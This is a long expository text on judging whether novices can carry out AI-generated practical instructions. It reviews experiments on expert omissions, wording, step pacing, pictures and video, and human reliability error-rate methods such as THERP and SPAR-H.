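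There is some evidence that restoring the missing steps improves performance. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to the usual cricothyrotomy lesson or to one built from interviews with six experts. On a plastic model, trainees given the usual lesson averaged 15.14 out of 19, while those given the new one averaged 17.75, losing about a third as many points. The comparison somewhat favors the new lesson, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews and a different instructor taught each group. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the same actions and decisions.

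A language model learns largely from what people have written, so it may well leave out the same steps that experts do. But its training data probably also include many questions from beginners who got stuck because a step was missing, so it may not always leave those steps out.

### Misjudging the beginner

Experts also misjudge how long novices will need. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds examined predictions of how long a first-time mobile phone user would take to do tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, she found that the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. If an evaluator bases a time limit on an expert's estimate, some novices may fail only because they ran out of time.

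Experiments with trivia questions suggest that knowing an answer is enough to distort people's estimates of how many novices know it. In *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge*, participants repeatedly studied facts and estimated what percentage of novices would know them. When they had to answer each question before estimating, studying moved their estimates further from the true percentages and left them less able to tell which questions novices found hard. The second problem is worse for task analysis. If a plumber thinks every step is half as hard as it is, an analyst can correct for that, but the analyst can't recover which steps are hard from a plumber who no longer knows.

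With trivia questions, inducing people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate. Trivia is very different from a practical task like plumbing, but this result is a reason to doubt that telling an expert to "think like a beginner" will achieve much. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) attributes the underlying difficulty to the fact that, to coach someone properly, an expert may need to understand accurately both the task and how the novice understands it.

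Someone who learned the task recently may know better than an expert which steps a novice needs. In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners instruct novices in wiring an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions were more abstract and contained fewer concrete statements. Novices taught by beginners did better on the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions.

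### When the expert is the grader

Experts who grade a model's answer can make the same mistakes. A plumber who reads "turn off the water" pictures the valve, the slot and the tap running dry, and may give the instruction full marks even though it mentions none of them.

A rubric, or fixed list of criteria, has the same problem if an expert writes it from memory, because steps the expert forgets don't become criteria. Suppose one model tells the novice to put the plug in the sink so that screws can't fall down the drain, and another model doesn't. If the plumber who wrote the rubric does this without thinking and so left it out, both answers get the same score even though the first is better. The expert's blind spot could therefore lead an evaluator to underestimate a model as well as overestimate it.

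This is an inference, since the surgeons in these studies were describing procedures, not marking them. The gain from prompting suggests that noticing a missing step may be easier than recalling it. However, the prompts came from a trained interviewer, and a fluent answer from a chatbot gives the reader little reason to ask what is missing.

### The case against spelling everything out

Telling the model to include everything can make the instructions harder to follow. If each of the five steps for the tap became four lines, and each of those became four more, the novice would have 80 lines to read while working and could lose their place each time they looked back at the page.

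Giving every step equal detail also hides the critical ones. In the table, turning off the water accounts for £30 of the novice's £43.50 expected loss, or 69%. A text that gave each step the same space would devote four-fifths of its length to the other 31%. The *p* × *c* rule is appealing partly because it produces uneven text, with four lines about the valve and one about the washer.

Detail can also hinder people who don't need it. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a commentary on research into learning, explains that information essential to a novice may be redundant for someone who knows more, and that presenting more than necessary can overload a learner. A novice who changes three taps in a weekend may no longer need all the detail by the third.

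When Hinds and colleagues gave the novices in the wiring experiment a different circuit task, those taught by experts did better than those taught by beginners. The abstract statements that had got in the way on the first task apparently helped people apply what they had learned to the new one. Concrete detail about a particular valve or slot may help more novices finish the job at hand, but it won't help much if the next sink has a lever instead. The extra detail may even do harm if the model invents some of it or the novice's equipment differs from the description.

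### Before anyone has tried the task

An analyst can learn a fair amount from a model's answer without recruiting novices. They can check whether the sub-steps add up to the whole step, whether each one has feedback, and which verbs need a procedure of their own. They can also ask what happens if the user gets a line wrong, and how serious the consequences are. Experts are good at answering this last question because they have seen the damage that mistakes cause, as a plumber has seen flooded kitchens.

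The quality of a task analysis depends on the analyst. Annett describes a study in which students, after some training, analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea. They did poorly, especially at constructing the hierarchy. Better training helped but did not solve the problem. A survey of working practitioners found that only half the studies stated a stopping rule. Annett regards an analyst's recommendations as hypotheses that only a test can confirm, and says that people "rarely, if ever" report such tests. Usability BoK, a reference site for interface designers, warns that hierarchical task analysis describes existing tasks and "is not a predictive tool".

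If the guessed failure rates in the table are right and failures are independent, the novice has a 52% chance of completing all five steps without one. That chance rises to 73% if the true rates are half the guesses, and falls to 25% if they are double. Turning off the water is the most dangerous step in all three cases, and would still be if its own rate were half the guess and all the others were double. A task analysis can therefore identify the critical step before anyone attempts the repair, but estimating how many novices will fix the tap requires measured error rates.

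## Experiments on wording, order and pictures

For decades, experimenters have given similar groups of people the same task with slightly different instructions and counted the errors. If the instructions differ only in that one group reads "slide" where another reads "move", the difference in errors shows how much the word matters. Most tasks involve toys, knots or video recorders, and most participants are students. The effects are often no bigger than one error per person, but one error at a critical step can ruin a procedure.

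### Specific verbs

In *Comprehending Procedural Instructions*, Schorr and Glock (1983) had 68 students build a toy loading cart from plastic parts that slide or snap together. Half got explicit "how to" information, such as "Slide a short rod through a clip". The other half got the same 16 steps with vaguer verbs, such as "Move a short rod through a clip". Some students worked from text, some from drawings and some from both. The drawings also differed between the two halves. Explicit drawings showed each new part next to where it belonged, with an arrow, while general ones showed it already in place.

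Students with explicit instructions left fewer errors uncorrected and took no longer to finish. The published analysis implies a difference of roughly one error per student, which is a worthwhile improvement for an edit as small as changing a verb or adding an arrow. These edits also concern the "how to" detail that the surgeons in the teaching studies often left out.

The comparison was imperfect because some of the general text is odd English, such as "Locate the long rod through the two angle blocks". The phrasing, as well as the lack of detail, may have confused students. One step even used "slide" in the general version and the less specific "attach" in the explicit one. The study was also too small, with about 11 students for each of the six sets of instructions, to show whether the verbs mattered more than the arrows.

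### Readability scores

Readability formulas look like a shortcut, because a computer can apply them to thousands of answers without recruiting a single reader. One of the best known, Rudolf Flesch's reading-ease score, depends only on the length of the sentences and the words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. Schorr and Glock's two versions can be used to test the formula. The step that begins "Slide a short rod through a clip" has 18 words and 19 syllables, which gives a score of 99. With "move" in place of "slide", the score is still 99 because both verbs have one syllable. The step about the long rod scores 104 with "slide" and 94 with "locate". The better instruction scores higher here, but only because "locate" has an extra syllable. "Put" would score as well as "slide" but give the reader less information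 about the movement.

The formula also doesn't measure order. Printing the 16 steps backwards would leave the score unchanged, even though the reader would reach the handles before having anything to attach them to. Deleting "turn off the water" from a plumber's instructions would barely change their score.

Redish points out in *Reading to Learn to Do* that writers often produce descriptions when people need instructions for immediate action. "The valve is under the sink" and "Close the valve under the sink" have the same number of words and syllables, so they get the same readability score, but only the second is an instruction.

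Scores and success may still be related despite these examples. A novice who gets lost in a 60-word sentence is unlikely to carry it out correctly, and a low score can flag such a sentence. But if a formula gives the same score to a procedure and its reverse, an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a novice could follow either.

### Added explanations

To help a novice, a writer may add headings, reasons and descriptions of what should happen. Duggan and Payne (2001), in *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, tested such additions with a computer simulation of a video recorder. Each of 32 students did four 14-step tasks, such as setting the machine to record a programme and then cancelling the recording. They did each task once with instructions and then again without them.

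For two of the tasks, the text was minimal, with steps like "Press the CANCEL button". For the other two, it was more elaborate, with added lines such as "This deletes the information in the selected line" and a title for each group of steps. Students spent about 25 seconds longer reading the elaborate text. They made about the same number of errors with either text, both on the first attempt and when they repeated the task from memory.

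Several of the added lines are success cues, which are predicted to help people notice failed steps. The experiment gave them little chance to do so, because whenever a student clicked the wrong button, the computer beeped, ignored the click and waited for another try. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the prediction. Someone applying a bandage gets no such signal when a step fails, so an experiment on bandages might come out differently.

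Some evidence also suggests that novices need connecting explanations more than other readers do. Duggan and Payne describe experiments by McNamara and colleagues (1996) with texts about mammals and heart disease. Readers who already knew something about the subject answered problem-solving questions better when the text left out some of the connections, apparently because they had to work them out. The fuller text was better for readers who knew little. This is only indirect evidence about instructions, because the texts were meant to be learned from rather than followed as procedures.

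### Noticing errors

In Schorr and Glock's study, no beep warned students when they misplaced a block. The researchers filmed the students and rated how they worked, which roughly indicates which students caught their own errors.

Students who checked their work after completing it left fewer errors (a correlation of −0.43) but took longer. Those who noticed mistakes quickly also left fewer errors (−0.53) and didn't take significantly longer. The number of repair strategies a student tried, such as rereading a step or experimenting with the parts, had almost no relation to the number of errors left but a very strong relation to the time taken (0.82). Planning at the outset made no measurable difference to errors or time.

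The correlation for noticing is partly built into the measure. Students who never noticed a mistake got the lowest rating, and a mistake that nobody notices usually stays in the model. The correlation for checking is more informative, but careful people may both check more and make fewer errors. Testing whether checking itself helps would require an experiment in which only some students are told to check.

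These results still fit the earlier arithmetic, in which raising the chance of noticing a failure helped more than making the model's advice perfect. They also suggest that if none of the repairs in a long list addresses the actual fault, a novice may spend a lot of time on them without improving the result.

### Reading ahead

Readers usually take in only a little before acting, and Duggan and Payne tested whether reading more at a time would be better. For two of the four tasks, students saw one step, dismissed it, carried it out, and then saw the next. For the other two, they saw three or four steps together and had to carry them out from memory.

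| Reading before acting | Errors on the first attempt | Errors later, without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Three or four steps | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Reading several steps at a time nearly tripled the average number of steps, out of 14, on which students went wrong on the first attempt, and more than doubled the time they took to carry out the steps. When students repeated the task without instructions, those who had learned it in groups of steps did better.

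For someone who needs to succeed only once, the first column is the one that matters. If errors occur independently at each step and any error ruins the task, about 56% of people reading one step at a time would get through all 14 steps, compared with 18% of those reading three or four. Errors had almost no consequences for the students in the experiment, because the simulation ignored wrong clicks. Duggan and Payne point out that a real recorder would have acted on many of them, and the user would then have had to find a way back.

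As the second column shows, students who had just completed the task still went wrong on three or four steps when they had to do it from memory. Whether they had just read a step therefore mattered more than how many steps they had read at once.

In a third experiment, with 40 students, Duggan and Payne let people consult the whole text whenever they liked. Half saw it beside the recorder, and half had to click to a separate screen to see it. The extra click encouraged students to remember several steps at once, and they looked at the instructions about eight times for 14 steps. Their first attempt took 37 seconds longer than the other group's, with no reliable difference in errors, but they made about one error fewer when they later worked from memory. Reading ahead is thus less harmful when people can choose how much to take in and can look again. Someone following a chatbot's answer on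 a nearby phone is in much the same position.

### Reading first or trying first

Many people don't open the instructions until they get stuck. In *Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks*, Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone (2007) compared this habit with reading first by having 80 students tie two decorative macramé knots. One group studied the instructions for three and a half minutes before touching the cords. Another spent the same time trying to tie the knots with only pictures of the finished knots, then got the instructions. A third group had the cords and instructions together from the start, and a fourth had only the pictures throughout.

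The students who read first finished faster than those who tried first, and about as fast as those who had everything together. When 73 of the students came back a week later and tied the knots without instructions, the groups did not differ.

The researchers left out the time spent looking at the instructions, which makes reading first seem quicker than it was. The knots were also easy. About 94% of the students tied each one correctly in the first session, so even most of those who had only pictures must have succeeded. The experiment can show that instructions save time, but it provides little evidence about whether they help people tie knots they would otherwise get wrong.

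A student who makes a false start with macramé can also untie the cord and start again. With glue, plaster or a haircut, trying first could use up the only attempt. A writer of instructions for such a task has good reason to put the irreversible step, and what must be ready before it, where a reader who skips ahead will still see them.

### First attempts and later ones

Detailed, specific steps tend to help people on a first attempt. More general instructions, which leave some of the problem for the reader to solve, tend to help them remember the procedure or apply it to a different task. Hinds and colleagues found the same pattern in their wiring experiment.

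The usual explanation is that effort during practice helps people learn. Duggan and Payne tested this with another 80 students by lighting up the correct button at every step for some of the tasks. With this help, students made almost no errors on the first attempt. When they later worked from memory, students who had read several steps at a time averaged 3.6 errors when they had found the buttons themselves and 4.3 when the computer had shown them. The help made no reliable difference for students who had read one step at a time.

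Telling people exactly what to do therefore reduces their later learning only if they would otherwise have done useful thinking. A novice who would have guessed at random or given up loses little learning by being told.

John Carroll's "minimal manuals" for computer software were designed for learning. As Duggan and Payne describe them, a typical one was less than a quarter as long as the manual it replaced. It set learners meaningful tasks, left them to work out some of the solution, and included information on recovering from errors. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone report that Carroll and colleagues found this kind of guided exploration more effective for learning word processing than a conventional step-by-step manual. But Carroll changed the length, the tasks and the error information together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show that a short answer is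 better for someone who needs to get one job right.

*Making sense of step-by-step procedures* (2000), a review of research on technical devices, concludes that users are willing to read explanations of how a device works. These explanations improve understanding and performance in the long term, but only if the writer ties them closely to the procedure. The review also finds support for explaining what the steps are for, but little evidence that describing the device's use in real life helps people understand the instructions.

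These studies probably understate the value of explanations, because the devices behaved as the text described. An explanation is most useful when something unexpected happens, as with the radiator valve that releases no air, and this can happen on a first attempt.

Whether a novice needs to learn the task or only complete it depends on the job. Someone bandaging one hand once, with the instructions open on the table, needs specific steps, but someone who will tape a football team's ankles all season needs to learn the skill and should probably accept a clumsier first week. Many practical projects involve both, since a tiler lays the first row once but cuts dozens of tiles. On this evidence, the safest choice for most novices who must succeed in a single attempt is to use specific steps, read a little at a time, and keep the text within reach.

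### The finished object

Several of Schorr and Glock's students thought they were building a toy car, and their models contained many errors. Their confusion is understandable because the text went through columns, axles, wheels and handles and mentioned a loading cart only in its last sentence. The researchers attributed the errors to this misinterpretation rather than to carelessness. A title might well have prevented the misinterpretation.

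Nobody could have worked out how to build the cart from the parts alone. In a pilot for an earlier study with a similar kit, ten students assembled the pieces without directions. Each built something different, and none of the results looked like a handcart.

Novick and Morse (2000), in *Folding a fish, making a mushroom*, tested how much a picture of the finished object helps people follow instructions. In three experiments, 180 students folded origami figures from text alone, from text with a picture of the finished figure, or from text with that picture and a diagram of each step. The final picture helped as much as the full set of diagrams when a figure needed only a few folds, but students with the final picture did no better than those with text alone when it needed many.

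The third experiment varied the number of folds separately from how easily people could infer the folds from the picture, and ease of inference turned out to be the main factor. A long procedure can therefore do without step-by-step diagrams if people can tell how to make the object by looking at it, while a short one may need them if people can't, as is often the case with folded paper figures.

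One practical test for a model's instructions is how much a picture of the finished product reveals about the steps. A photograph of an assembled bookcase shows where nearly every board goes, so a novice may need few other pictures. A photograph of a well-risen loaf reveals very little about kneading, and although it can serve as a success cue at the end, by then the novice can no longer fix the dough.

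### Pictures and words together

Stone and Glock (1980) ran the earlier study of the toy cart, *How Do Young Adults Read Directions With and Without Pictures*. They gave 90 students text, line drawings or both, and counted the errors left in the finished model. They designed the drawings and text to contain the same information.

Students with both text and drawings left an average of 0.6 errors, compared with 2.5 for those with text alone and 3.3 for those with drawings alone. The difference between text alone and drawings alone was too small to be reliable, so neither was clearly better.

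The study gives stronger evidence for adding text to pictures than for adding pictures to text, because the researchers randomly assigned students to drawings alone or drawings with text but recruited the text-only group later. That group came from the same pool of students and scored about the same as the others on a test of spatial ability, so a serious mismatch is unlikely but possible.

The drawings mainly helped students turn parts the right way round. Students who had both text and drawings spent about 309 seconds looking at the text and only 66 at the drawings, in an average of 36 glances of less than two seconds each. They seem to have worked mainly from the text and used the drawings to check it.

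Three years later, Schorr and Glock found that the format of the instructions had no statistically significant effect on the total number of errors, although students with text alone were much slower. They had fewer students in each group, redrew the pictures and rewrote the text, and any of these changes could explain why their result differed from the earlier one. In both studies, students made fewer orientation errors whenever they had pictures.

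The format also affected other kinds of error. Students with pictures alone were less likely to attach a part in the wrong place, but more likely to leave parts out or build something that wobbled. A drawing can show where a bolt goes far more quickly than a sentence, but it may not show how tight the bolt should be. The instruction to tighten the nuts from above and below, which was omitted in *AssemblyLens*, is the kind of detail that needs words.

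Drawings vary in quality, as sentences do. *Designing Effective Step-By-Step Assembly Instructions*, by Agrawala, Phan and colleagues, describes a computer system that applies design principles drawn from psychological research on how people think about assembly. Stone and Glock used plain perspective drawings without arrows or exploded views, and thought that better drawings might have worked better than the text. Schorr and Glock added arrows to their explicit drawings, and the students who saw only pictures had no clear disadvantage in total errors. This result fits Stone and Glock's suggestion, but the two studies differed in too many ways to confirm it.

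Stone and Glock also made the text easier to follow by teaching every student the names of the parts before assembly. The students learned the names from labelled drawings and had to identify every part without a mistake. A novice with a bag of unlabelled fittings and a text-only answer from a chatbot has had no such training. When the instructions call for a "nut hub", a picture may help the novice pick up the right part. The experiment doesn't measure this benefit, so it probably understates how much pictures help a beginner.

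### Video

A video can show details of a movement that are hard to show in a drawing, such as how firmly someone pulls a bandage while winding it. Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, combined 76 comparisons from 26 studies of what people learned from moving and still pictures. People who saw moving pictures scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the moving-picture groups did better than about 64% of those with still pictures.

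For tasks that required physical skill, the advantage was 1.06 standard deviations, and the corresponding figure is about 86%. This estimate is based on only five comparisons from two studies. In one study, military recruits learned to take a machine gun apart, and three comparisons gave advantages of 1.10 to 1.44. In the other, students learned to bandage a hand, and two comparisons gave advantages of 0.52 and 0.61. These last two results are not independent, because the study compared the same video with two sets of still pictures.

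The bandaging figures are probably the better guide to everyday tasks, and they still show a moderately large effect. All five comparisons used real video rather than computer animation, so it is hard to separate the effect of realism from the effect of movement. Across the whole analysis, animations that only decorated the material gave no advantage.

Höffler and Leutner also point out that a moving picture disappears as soon as the next one replaces it. The viewer has to remember what happened, much like the students who had to remember three or four steps at once. Pausing and replaying would help, but may be awkward for someone with one hand in a half-finished bandage. The analysis measured what people had learned and left out studies with more than minimal interactivity, so it doesn't show how much a novice gains from a video they can stop and start while working.

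### What limits these findings

The tasks were short, so there was little chance of fatigue, interruptions or errors discovered only the next day. A recorder task took two or three minutes, and the toy cart had 16 steps. In a longer procedure, a feature that prevents one error in 16 steps could prevent many, or it could make the text so long that readers lose their place. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

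The devices are dated, but their age matters less than how they behave. The simulated video recorder was unusually forgiving, so conclusions from it should apply best to software that blocks wrong choices and less well to work with wood, dough or skin.

Students at selective universities are also better readers than many people who need instructions, as Stone and Glock said of their own sample. Duggan and Payne found weak evidence that students with more experience of video recorders gained more from reading several steps at a time, and warned that such large groups of steps might harm learning for others, such as elderly people.

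The most important caveat for model-generated text is that these experiments started from instructions that worked. Stone and Glock tested their drawings and revised their text to remove ambiguities, and Duggan and Payne adapted the manufacturer's manual. A chatbot's answer may be clear, specific and wrong. An explicit verb should help a reader carry out a correct step, but for the same reason it could help them carry out a wrong one more faithfully. Model-generated pictures raise the same concern, since a drawing that shows a bracket upside down would mislead readers about orientation, which is what they use drawings to check.

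The table's evidence rating for each feature takes these limits into account. The effects can't be added across rows, because the studies used different tasks and rarely combined the features.

| Feature | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific verbs and arrows | About one uncorrected error fewer, no extra time | Moderate: one experiment with 68 students (Schorr and Glock) | Toy assembly |
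| Added headings, reasons and feedback lines | Longer reading, no measurable change in errors | Weak, because the device signalled every error (Duggan and Payne) | Simulated recorder |
| One step at a time instead of three or four | Fewer errors on the first attempt, somewhat more later from memory | Fairly strong for the first attempt, with a repeat in a second experiment (Duggan and Payne) | Simulated recorder |
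| Instructions from the start instead of after a first try | Faster first attempt, no difference a week later | Moderate for speed, very weak for success (Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone) | Knots |
| Picture of the finished object | Helps if the reader can infer the steps from it | Fairly strong: three experiments with 180 students (Novick and Morse) | Origami |
| Pictures added to text | Fewer parts the wrong way round; mixed results for total errors | Moderate for orientation, weak for the total (Stone and Glock; Schorr and Glock) | Toy assembly |
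| Text added to pictures | Fewer omissions and wobbly joints; mixed results for total errors | Moderate (Stone and Glock; Schorr and Glock) | Toy assembly |
| Video instead of still pictures | Better learning of physical skills | Weak to moderate: five comparisons from two studies (Höffler and Leutner) | Weapon disassembly, bandaging |
| Explanation of how the device works | Better performance in the long term if tied to the steps | Moderate for learning, untested here for faults (*Making sense of step-by-step procedures*) | Technical devices |
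| Higher readability score | Unknown; the score ignores missing steps and wrong order | No direct test, only worked examples | Any written procedure |

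## Error rates and models of step difficulty

The experiments on wording show how changing a text alters the number of errors. To judge whether a novice will complete a whole procedure, an evaluator also needs the chance of an error at each step. Engineers in industries that rely on written procedures estimate these chances using human reliability analysis. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, trace the practice to the 1950s, when Sandia, a weapons laboratory, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems.

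### Looking up an error

The best-known method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia set out in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst divides a job into steps, lists the possible errors at each step, and looks up a probability for each error. The table shows some of these probabilities, taken from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide. Each range covers the 5th to the 95th percentile of the estimate's uncertainty.

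| Error | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step from a list of up to ten, without ticking steps off | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |
| Leaving out a step from a longer list, ticking each one off properly | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |
| Leaving out a step from a longer list, without ticking steps off | 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Leaving out a step when the operator doesn't use the written procedure | 5% | 1–25% |
| Misreading a number on a digital display | 0.1% | 0.03–0.3% |
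| Misreading a number on a graph | 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Choosing the wrong control among similar ones told apart only by labels | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |

The analyst then adjusts the figures for the circumstances. For experienced operators under moderately high stress, the NRC tells analysts to double the chance of error at a step that needs one well-defined action, and to multiply it by five if the operator must make decisions or keep track of several things. The chance doubles again if the operator wears protective clothing, because people who are hot and uncomfortable hurry. Analysts also adjust for inexperience, which the worksheet defines as less than six months' experience, but a novice in the sense used here may have almost none.

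One of the guide's exercises shows how the pieces fit together. Once a month, an operator tests a backup diesel generator and must then set it to start automatically again. The exercise assumes that one operator in 20 doesn't use the written procedure, and that half of those who do use it fail to tick off the steps properly. The chance of leaving the generator in the wrong setting is

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.003 = 0.0087

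or a little under 1%. The few operators who ignore the procedure account for 29% of that.

Forgetting to reset the generator would be a post-completion error. THERP makes no special allowance for these errors, since the NRC guide assigns the same probability to omitting any step on a given list. THERP's 5% omission rate for working without the procedure is not far from the 8.6% found in the doughnut-machine experiment, but an analyst using the table would not have predicted how much an interruption raised the rate in the experiment.

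The equipment can change the chance of an error even when the instructions stay the same. In another exercise, an operator tests a pump and then restores three valves and a switch. The chance of an error is about 1% if the controls are easy to tell apart, and about 3% if the controls look alike, a label is unclear, and a valve sticks and doesn't show its position.

### Multipliers for poor procedures and low training

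THERP is laborious because the analyst has to break every job into its parts, which a later method, SPAR-H, doesn't require. As Boring and Blackman describe it, the analyst starts from a base error rate and multiplies it by up to eight factors, such as stress and the quality of the procedure. The worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce give a base rate of 0.1% for an action and 1% for a diagnosis (working out what is going on).

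| Condition | Multiplier for an action | Multiplier for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience or training | 3 | 10 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Procedure available but poor | 5 | 5 |
| Procedure incomplete | 20 | 20 |
| No procedure | 50 | 50 |

Someone with low training who performs an action from a poor procedure therefore fails 0.001 × 3 × 5 = 1.5% of the time. An incomplete procedure raises that to 6%. For a diagnosis, low training and an incomplete procedure give a failure rate of 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 200%, which is impossible.

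The worksheets have a correction for this, but they call for it only when three or more factors are unfavourable. If *b* is the base rate and *M* is the product of the multipliers, the corrected failure rate is

*P* = *bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1)

The method does not call for the correction here, but applying it gives an error probability of 67%. With high stress as a third unfavourable factor, the method does apply the correction, and the result is 80%. The method therefore gives an impossible probability for a calm operator but a sensible one for an operator under high stress. This flaw is minor in a nuclear plant, where nearly everyone has good training and a good procedure, but a novice following a chatbot's answer starts at the end of the scale where the method fails.

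The relative sizes of SPAR-H's multipliers are more useful than its absolute error rates. An incomplete procedure multiplies the estimated error rate by four times as much as a badly written one. This matters for instructions based on expert knowledge, because experts often leave out decisions and rarely notice the gap. Inexperience also raises the estimated error rate much more for diagnosis than for action, which agrees with Rasmussen's account of what happens when no rule fits. But the scale has no level for a procedure that is complete and clear but wrong, which a language model can easily write.

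### Where the numbers came from

Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, called the project's error data "derived" and its probabilities "generic". Swain's group had collected figures on human performance in weapons work during the 1960s and relied heavily on judgment to extend them to nuclear plants. According to the NRC guide, many of the Handbook's estimates are identical, which would be unlikely if they came from independent counts of different errors.

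Most of SPAR-H's multipliers are based on THERP, so agreement between the two methods isn't much evidence for either. For instance, SPAR-H's error rate for an action without a procedure is 50 × 0.1% = 5%, the same as THERP's rate for a step when the operator doesn't use the procedure.

*Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports* (Voska and O'Brien, 1984) uses the reports that plants file after incidents to estimate how likely people are to make errors. Those reports can supply a count of errors, but calculating a probability also requires the number of times people did the step correctly, which nobody reports.

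Kelly and Boring's figures have the same gap. Among reports from 40 teams that inspected nuclear incidents, 65% identified problems with procedures and 40% problems with training. These figures seem to support SPAR-H's heavier penalties for bad procedures, but the support would be stronger if inspectors had also counted bad procedures at plants where nothing went wrong. The NRC has since compiled more data tables, including one meant to help analysts recognise the conditions that lead to errors.

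### Fifty steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long procedure. If a flat-pack wardrobe has 50 critical steps and the builder gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.99^50, or about 61%, assuming errors are independent. If the builder notices and repairs half of the errors, only 0.5% of steps remain wrong, and the chance of success rises to 78%.

In general, if there are *N* critical steps, *e* is the chance of an error at each, and *R* is the share of errors that the builder recovers from (*n* × *r* in the earlier formula), the chance of success is

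*S* = (1 − *e*(1 − *R*))^*N*

| Error rate per step | No recovery | Half recovered | 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | 36% | 61% | 90% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

Recovering half of the errors has the same effect as preventing half of them. An error rate of 10% would make the wardrobe nearly hopeless without recovery, but a builder who makes errors at that rate and repairs nine in ten does as well as one who has an error rate of 1% and repairs none. Success cues could therefore help as much as better wording, provided that the errors they reveal can still be repaired. A builder can usually fix a panel put on backwards, but not a door with a screw driven through its front.

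The same arithmetic magnifies any uncertainty in the error rate. THERP's estimate for skipping a step in a long list, when steps aren't ticked off, is 1%, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Over 50 steps, the share of builders who skip nothing would be 86% at the lowest rate and 22% at the highest. That spread is too wide to be much use as a prediction, and it includes only THERP's stated uncertainty for trained operators.

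The predicted success rate also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose a writer splits each of the 50 steps into two lines, and an analyst gives every line a 1% chance of error. The prediction falls from 61% to 37%, although the wardrobe is no harder to build and the instructions may be easier to follow. An analyst who compared two chatbots' answers by counting lines would penalise the answer that explained more.

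### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the success rates of each step assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next. In practice errors cluster, partly because some people make more of them than others. Suppose nine builders in ten get each step right 99.9% of the time, and the tenth only 90.9% of the time. The average is still 99%. But 95% of the careful builders finish without an error and almost none of the others do, so 86% of the whole group succeed, rather than the 61% calculated from the average. Multiplying a group's average success rate per step will usually underestimate how many people finish without an error.

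Errors also cluster because they share a cause. In one of the NRC's exercises, a technician sets a reference voltage and then adjusts three instruments to match it. If the reference is wrong, all three instruments will be wrong. The technician expects the instruments to need a large adjustment, so making one doesn't seem odd. If the reference has a 1% chance of being wrong, all three instruments will be wrong one time in a hundred, compared with one time in a million if each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong.

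Dependence is more harmful when it is between the person who makes an error and the person who is supposed to catch it. THERP and SPAR-H have five levels of dependence. If *p* is the chance that a checker working independently misses an error, low dependence raises it to (1 + 19*p*)/20, moderate dependence to (1 + 6*p*)/7, and high dependence to (1 + *p*)/2. The table applies these formulas to the wardrobe, with an error rate of 1% and a checker who would independently miss 5% of errors.

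| Dependence | Errors the checker misses | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 98% |
| Low | 10% | 95% |
| Moderate | 19% | 91% |
| High | 53% | 77% |
| Complete | 100% | 61% |

With high dependence, adding a checker reduces errors about as much as having the builder catch half of their own. The NRC assumes this level for two operators in the same control room when one is busy on the telephone and largely trusts the other. In the generator exercise, sending a second operator to check the switch cuts the risk by a factor of 17, but the guide warns that a checker ordinarily helps much less. It also warns that some plants treat a supervisor's signature on the test form as proof that the test was done correctly, when it confirms only that the operator signed.

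A novice who photographs the half-built wardrobe and asks the model whether it looks right may be relying on a check that is highly dependent on the model's original errors. If the model confused the left and right side panels when it wrote the instructions, it could well approve the same mistake in the photograph. A success cue such as "the drawer should slide without catching" is more independent, because if the panels are swapped, the drawer will catch even if the model approves the photograph.

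### Predicting difficulty from the task

THERP's omission rates do not account for what a step involves. Other researchers have tried to predict difficulty from the content of a task. In *A study on the development of a task complexity measure*, Park and Jung (2007) built a score called TACOM for emergency procedures in nuclear plants. It combines five measures, including how much information operators must manage, how complex the logic of the steps is, how many actions there are, and how much operators must know about the system to recognise the problem.

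Tests of TACOM mainly compared its scores with effort and time. In *A Study on the Validity of a Task Complexity Measure*, Park and Jung (2006) asked 18 operators to rate the workload of 23 emergency tasks and compared the ratings with the tasks' scores. Their further validity study (2008) compared the scores with response times from simulated emergencies at two plants. A task can be slow and tiring without often going wrong, so neither comparison gives a failure rate. Later work on computerised control rooms did relate the scores to errors, but these were also made by operators, not novices.

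Research on object assembly is closer to a novice's problem. *Identifying the task variables that predict object assembly difficulty* (Jones, Richardson and Torrance, 2006) looks for physical attributes that make an object hard to assemble. *Identifying the task characteristics that predict children's construction task performance* (Richardson, Jones and colleagues) reports four characteristics that affected difficulty for children aged 7 to 8 and 10 to 11. A regression model from earlier research with adults also predicted the children's performance.

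That is encouraging because it suggests that what makes an object hard for one group also makes it hard for a less capable one. But the adults' success rate may not apply to the children. If every child took three times as long as an adult on every object, the adult model would still rank the objects correctly.

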